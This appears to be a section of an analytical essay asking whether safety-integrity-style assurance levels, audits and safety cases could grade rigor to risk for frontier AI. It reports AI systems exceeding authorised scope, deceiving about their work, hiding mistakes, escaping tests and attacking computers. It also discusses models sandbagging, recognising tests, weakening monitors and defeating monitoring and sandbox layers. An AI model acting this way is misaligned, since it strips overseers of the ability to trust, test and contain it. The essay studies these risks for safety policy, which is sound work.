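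These models are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for certifying that a risk is low. Anterola and colleagues calculated that access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the extra harm below $1 billion. A developer that claims its restrictions are sufficient would need data on how often they fail, for instance how many criminals get through its identity checks. The models also show which assumptions most affect the result, so experts who disagree about the total can find out where they differ. But the tests behind them go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues used a set of hacking puzzles, of which the best AI model at the time solved about 60%. By July 2026, AI models were solving about 93%, so the set could no longer distinguish between the strongest ones.

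Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all under fixed test conditions, rather than basing the rule on the dollar figures. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommended using a risk estimate to help choose a capability threshold that outsiders can check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as still at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries, and calls for more research on when analysts can rely on experts' estimates.

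It also matters who makes the estimates, because there is an incentive to produce low ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a government-run project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. She proposes that a team independent of the people managing the risks calculate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, and that development stop if the risk passes a set limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar division of work for private companies, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the results and regulators compare them with a limit.

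### Whether anyone has set a limit

No major AI developer appears to have adopted a maximum probability of catastrophe. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define these by a model's capabilities instead of by risk. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had explicitly stated a risk tolerance of the kind they proposed. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues quoted thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which contains a probability. DeepMind's come closest because they refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but they do not give a number for it.

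The main AI laws do not set a limit on risk either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Those numbers set the size of the harm, but neither law limits its probability. The EU's AI Act requires measures in proportion to the severity and probability of a risk, and the accompanying code of practice calls for companies to model the most serious risks. The Act's best-known number, 10²⁵ computing operations, is only the amount of training computation above which models face stricter rules.

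*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. But developers choose the thresholds themselves, and according to Anterola and colleagues, California can penalise a company only for failing to follow its own framework. A developer can therefore comply without stating what chance of a catastrophe it considers acceptable.

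## Can AI levels tie rigor to risk as the older schemes do?

Nobody has set a limit on the risk from AI, but levels can work without one, as they do for aircraft software. Feakins and colleagues see AI companies' levels as a potential analogue of SILs, though they mention long-standing reservations about SILs. They suggest that the industry write standards for the hazards these levels cover, similar to ISO 26262 for cars. They do not examine whether the conditions that make levels useful elsewhere also hold for AI.

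An AI level would do the same job as a SIL or a design assurance level if six things were true:

- Developers can classify the severity of a failure in advance.
- They know methods that make the dangerous failure rarer.
- Designs change slowly enough for experience with old ones to count for new ones.
- Early failures are survivable, and people report them.
- The system does not work against its assessors.
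- The assessors are independent of the developer.

The older schemes do not fully meet these conditions either. Boeing misjudged the severity of an MCAS failure, and nobody has shown that the methods for SIL 4 achieve the failure rate that level requires. A fair test is therefore whether AI levels fall much further short of the conditions.

### Classifying severity in advance

OpenAI already sorts dangers before they occur. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger is a priority if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring dangers to be measurable can leave out serious ones that nobody knows how to test for. In 2025, OpenAI treated "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as a subject for research and did not yet give it levels. The FAA, by contrast, sets design requirements for some equipment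 whose risks it cannot calculate, such as emergency lighting.

A general-purpose model is also harder to classify than an aircraft part. The FAA's windshear detector can fail in only three ways, no matter how complicated its software is. A language model can write code, advise a chemist or operate other programs, so the worst harm it could cause depends on what people connect it to.

DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found no criticality analysis, the step that rates how bad a failure could be and sets the rigor to match. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in another paper it had left the exact threshold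 for society to decide. It also had not specified whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers rated severity, exposure and controllability themselves, as carmakers do. They counted harm as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Severity was high because the safety case was about severe harm. Exposure was substantial even if only DeepMind used the model, because DeepMind's technology affects the whole world. Controllability was doubtful because a scheming model would hide what it was doing. They concluded that a car or aircraft system with this profile would face the most stringent requirements, and that the safety case fell short of them. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to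 make one or meant it as research.

So outsiders can apply an existing scale to a frontier model, at least roughly. But the same reasoning would put almost any frontier model in the top class, and a scale that gives every product the same grade cannot reduce the work required for the less dangerous ones.

Developers can partly solve this by grading a model's abilities together with its access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI required live monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or testing. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models, so limiting it to the more dangerous work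 saves money.

Developers can identify systems that belong in the top class, but showing that a capable model belongs in a lower one is much harder, because it requires ruling out uses that nobody has thought of.

### Whether known methods make the failure rarer

Putting a model in the top class helps only if the class prescribes methods that work. Feakins and colleagues cite an encouraging result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which used a training method called deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction is the difference between one SIL and the next. But getting from 1% to 1 in 100,000 would take three more reductions of that size, and the rate in use may differ from the rate measured in tests.

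A developer also cannot count on repeating its success with the next model. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It exceeded its authorised scope and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI's tests caught these problems before release, but its training had not prevented them.

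Companies know more about containing a model than about aligning it. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security. It believes frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. Much of this is conventional computer security, and a standard could list the requirements.

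Such standards may be coming. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI also wants international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), these international standards would not be a licensing system or a compulsory check before release, and each government would decide whether to make them law.

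An AI level could therefore specify containment much as DO-178C specifies software development, but it could not yet specify how to produce an aligned model.

### Experience with earlier models

Airliners may owe much of their safety to designs that change slowly and fly for decades. By contrast, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. DeepMind intended its safety case to cover immediate successors for only four months, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that it would remain valid even that long. The case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers spend those months trying to add some of them. A model that understands its own situation, for example, is a more useful assistant but is also better able to scheme.

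Outside assessments go out of date just as fast. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

One could reply that AI companies gain experience quickly. If customers give a model a million tasks a day, it will complete 30 million in a month. If none ended in a dangerous failure, the formula for failure-free running would put the rate of such failures below 1 in 10 million per task, with 95% confidence. This holds only if somebody notices every failure, and only for that model and those kinds of task.

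At the rate companies now replace models, experience is useful mainly for the parts they keep from one model to the next, such as sandboxes and monitoring systems. It would become more useful for the models themselves if companies kept each one in use longer.

### Whether early failures are survivable and reported

People also have to survive the early failures and hear about them. So far the failures have been survivable. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions. The systems breached or tried to breach organisations, including US government websites, hid mistakes, and moved files onto the open internet. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other computers.

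OpenAI has relied on what it calls "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Bishop's model of software repair shows when this can work. In his example, where only 1 failure in 1,000 led to an accident, the expected number of accidents from one fault was 0.01. If more capable models caused a disaster in 1 failure out of 10, and engineers still managed to fix the fault after only 1 failure in 10, the expected number would be:

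0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned shortly before October 2026. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in the Business Times article *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Reporting is less reliable than survival. DT Next says the escaped models acted without their companies' knowledge. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously, and it has since proposed common rules for classifying and reporting incidents, according to InfoCom.

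Companies can therefore still learn from failures, as aviation did. They will be less able to do so as models become capable of more damage, which is also when a high assurance level would matter most.

### Systems that may work against their assessors

A valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Common Criteria evaluators have to allow for adaptive attackers, but the product they are testing does not itself try to deceive them. A scheming model might, by recognising a test and behaving well until it is over. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents already seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their test was scored.

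A little arithmetic shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Safe models always pass the test, and dangerous ones pass 1% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is safe is:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

Now suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and always pass, while the rest still pass 1% of the time. Dangerous models then pass 50.5% of the time overall, and the probability after a pass is:

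1 ÷ (1 + 0.505) ≈ 66%

If those models recognise every test of this kind, no number of further passes can raise the figure above 67%.

Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but had not ruled it out. They also describe a slower danger, in which a misaligned model slightly weakens the systems that test and monitor AI, making the tests easier for its successor. A model could do this because companies use AI to write and review code, including the code for those systems. Barrett and colleagues rated the plausibility of this danger as low to moderate, but rising.

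The best reply is that many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can check it for signs of deception. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block them from proceeding, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommends hiding the written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach models to disguise it. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI has since suggested that the first safety threshold shared by all companies should concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before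 labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

This condition probably holds for models too weak to recognise a test or plan around it, but it is least certain for the models that would belong in the highest class.

### Independent assessors and AI Assurance Levels

In 2025, most of the bodies that reviewed frontier models belonged to the companies that built the models. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and DeepMind's AGI Safety Council among these internal bodies. Outsiders such as METR have done serious reviews, but they depend on the developers for access.

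A dispute at OpenAI shows how awkward that dependence can be. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers. According to Mediafax, it accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers said they had acted within their responsibilities. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

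Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They also give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or a little longer, with its safety filters on and off, and read some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
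| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff, and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples they examine, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
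| AAL-4, very high | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware itself | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

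These levels resemble the Common Criteria's EALs more than SILs, because they grade the examination, not the product. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels are also not yet tied to severity. Regulators could tie them by, for example, requiring an AAL-3 audit for any model that OpenAI would rate Critical, but nobody can yet do one.

The proposal deals with deception by companies more thoroughly than with deception by models. AAL-2 auditors would look for sandbagging, partly by examining a model's internals, but researchers can learn only a limited amount that way. Surprise inspections and hardware checks can reveal a hidden training run, but not whether a fully disclosed model is scheming.

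Independence is still the easiest of the six conditions to meet. Many of the measures it needs are organisational, such as limits on auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they examine.

### Levels and safety cases

From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would check the company's safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

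卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a proposed procedure in which one group writes the safety case, then someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the first group must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and the company would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

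The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. thezvi thought the September proposal would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, though he wasn't sure it would be enough.

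Starting during training partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint about safety cases for finished models. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety.

Like other fixed standards, levels work poorly for unusual systems. A checklist written before July 2026 might well have required a sandbox but no assessment of what hundreds of agents could do by working together. And because a level's requirements come without stated reasons, an engineer facing a new kind of model cannot tell which of them still make sense.

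But a safety case can rest on a weak assumption that its writers no longer notice. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because people under ordinary oversight could not cause it. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a faulty software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

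The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both cases were mistakes, not sabotage. The CrowdStrike case still weakens the assumption, because if a mistake can pass ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberate fault that looks like a mistake might pass them too.

Safety cases also take time to review. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind review, or four person-months. At that pace, a review would take up most of the four months for which DeepMind expected its argument to hold. A larger team could work faster, but if every company wrote a new case for each major training run, the reviews would require many skilled people.

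Levels and safety cases fit together well. A level could determine how strong a safety case must be and who must check it, and developers could use the case to explain why the evidence is strong enough for that particular model. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers compare the rigor of a case with the criticality of the system. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to all frontier reinforcement learning runs without grading them. OpenAI could use the grades in its Preparedness Framework, so that a model rated Critical would need, for instance, an outside review as well as a dissenting report from a colleague.

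### What grading implies for alignment standards

Critics of Yudkowsky's security mindset object that it would in effect forbid large learned systems. Grading systems by risk makes this objection much weaker. A chess program or a spam filter would fall in a low class with light requirements, so a very strict standard for the top class would not apply to most AI.

But anyone who cites engineering practice against Yudkowsky must also accept that a model capable of contributing to a catastrophe belongs in the top class, and that engineers do not relax the requirements for that class because the product is useful or the work is hard. Robinson reached a similar conclusion from inside the industry when he asked for safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

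The critics' best reply is that the older schemes allow some risk to remain even in their top class, so demanding proof that an AI system can never cause harm would go beyond them. But those schemes accept the remaining risk only after somebody has reduced it and argued that what is left is tolerable. DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own safety case but did not estimate how much risk they left. Without such estimates, or an agreed limit to compare them with, a company that accepts the remaining risk relies mostly on its own judgement, and most of the people exposed to the risk have no say.

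Redundancy gives the critics a stronger argument. Aviation lets two independent Level B programs replace one Level A program. By the same reasoning, alignment might not have to be nearly perfect if other safeguards can catch its failures. OpenAI describes its own protections as several layers that make it less dependent on any one. But redundancy can also be an added demand on AI companies. Robinson himself wants them to have redundant systems like those of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

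How much credit the layers deserve depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose alignment, monitoring and the sandbox each fail in 1 dangerous situation out of 100. If their failures are independent, all three will fail together with a probability of:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

But a misaligned model may try to defeat the other two layers. If it gets past the monitor half the time and then out of the sandbox 1 time in 10, the probability is:

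0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

That is 500 times higher. A monitor built from a similar model may also share the blind spots of the model it watches. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, which will make independence harder to show.

Some layers depend much less on AI. A model can't get online through cleverness alone if its computer has no physical connection to the internet, although it might still persuade a person to carry something out for it. Developers could apply the strictest requirements to simple barriers like this, much as an aircraft manufacturer can use a less assured component if an independent Level A system would also have to fail for an accident to happen. Yudkowsky's demand for a short argument with few assumptions would then apply to the barrier, where engineers have some chance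 of meeting it, and the model could meet a lower standard.

This works best during research, because customers want models that can use the internet, change files and run other software, and each kind of access removes part of the barrier. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment becomes more important as a model gains broader access. If a model could get past every monitor and barrier, alignment would be the only layer of protection left. Aviation's single-failure rule would then forbid the design unless experienced engineers agreed that an alignment failure was too implausible to consider. No developer can yet make that case.
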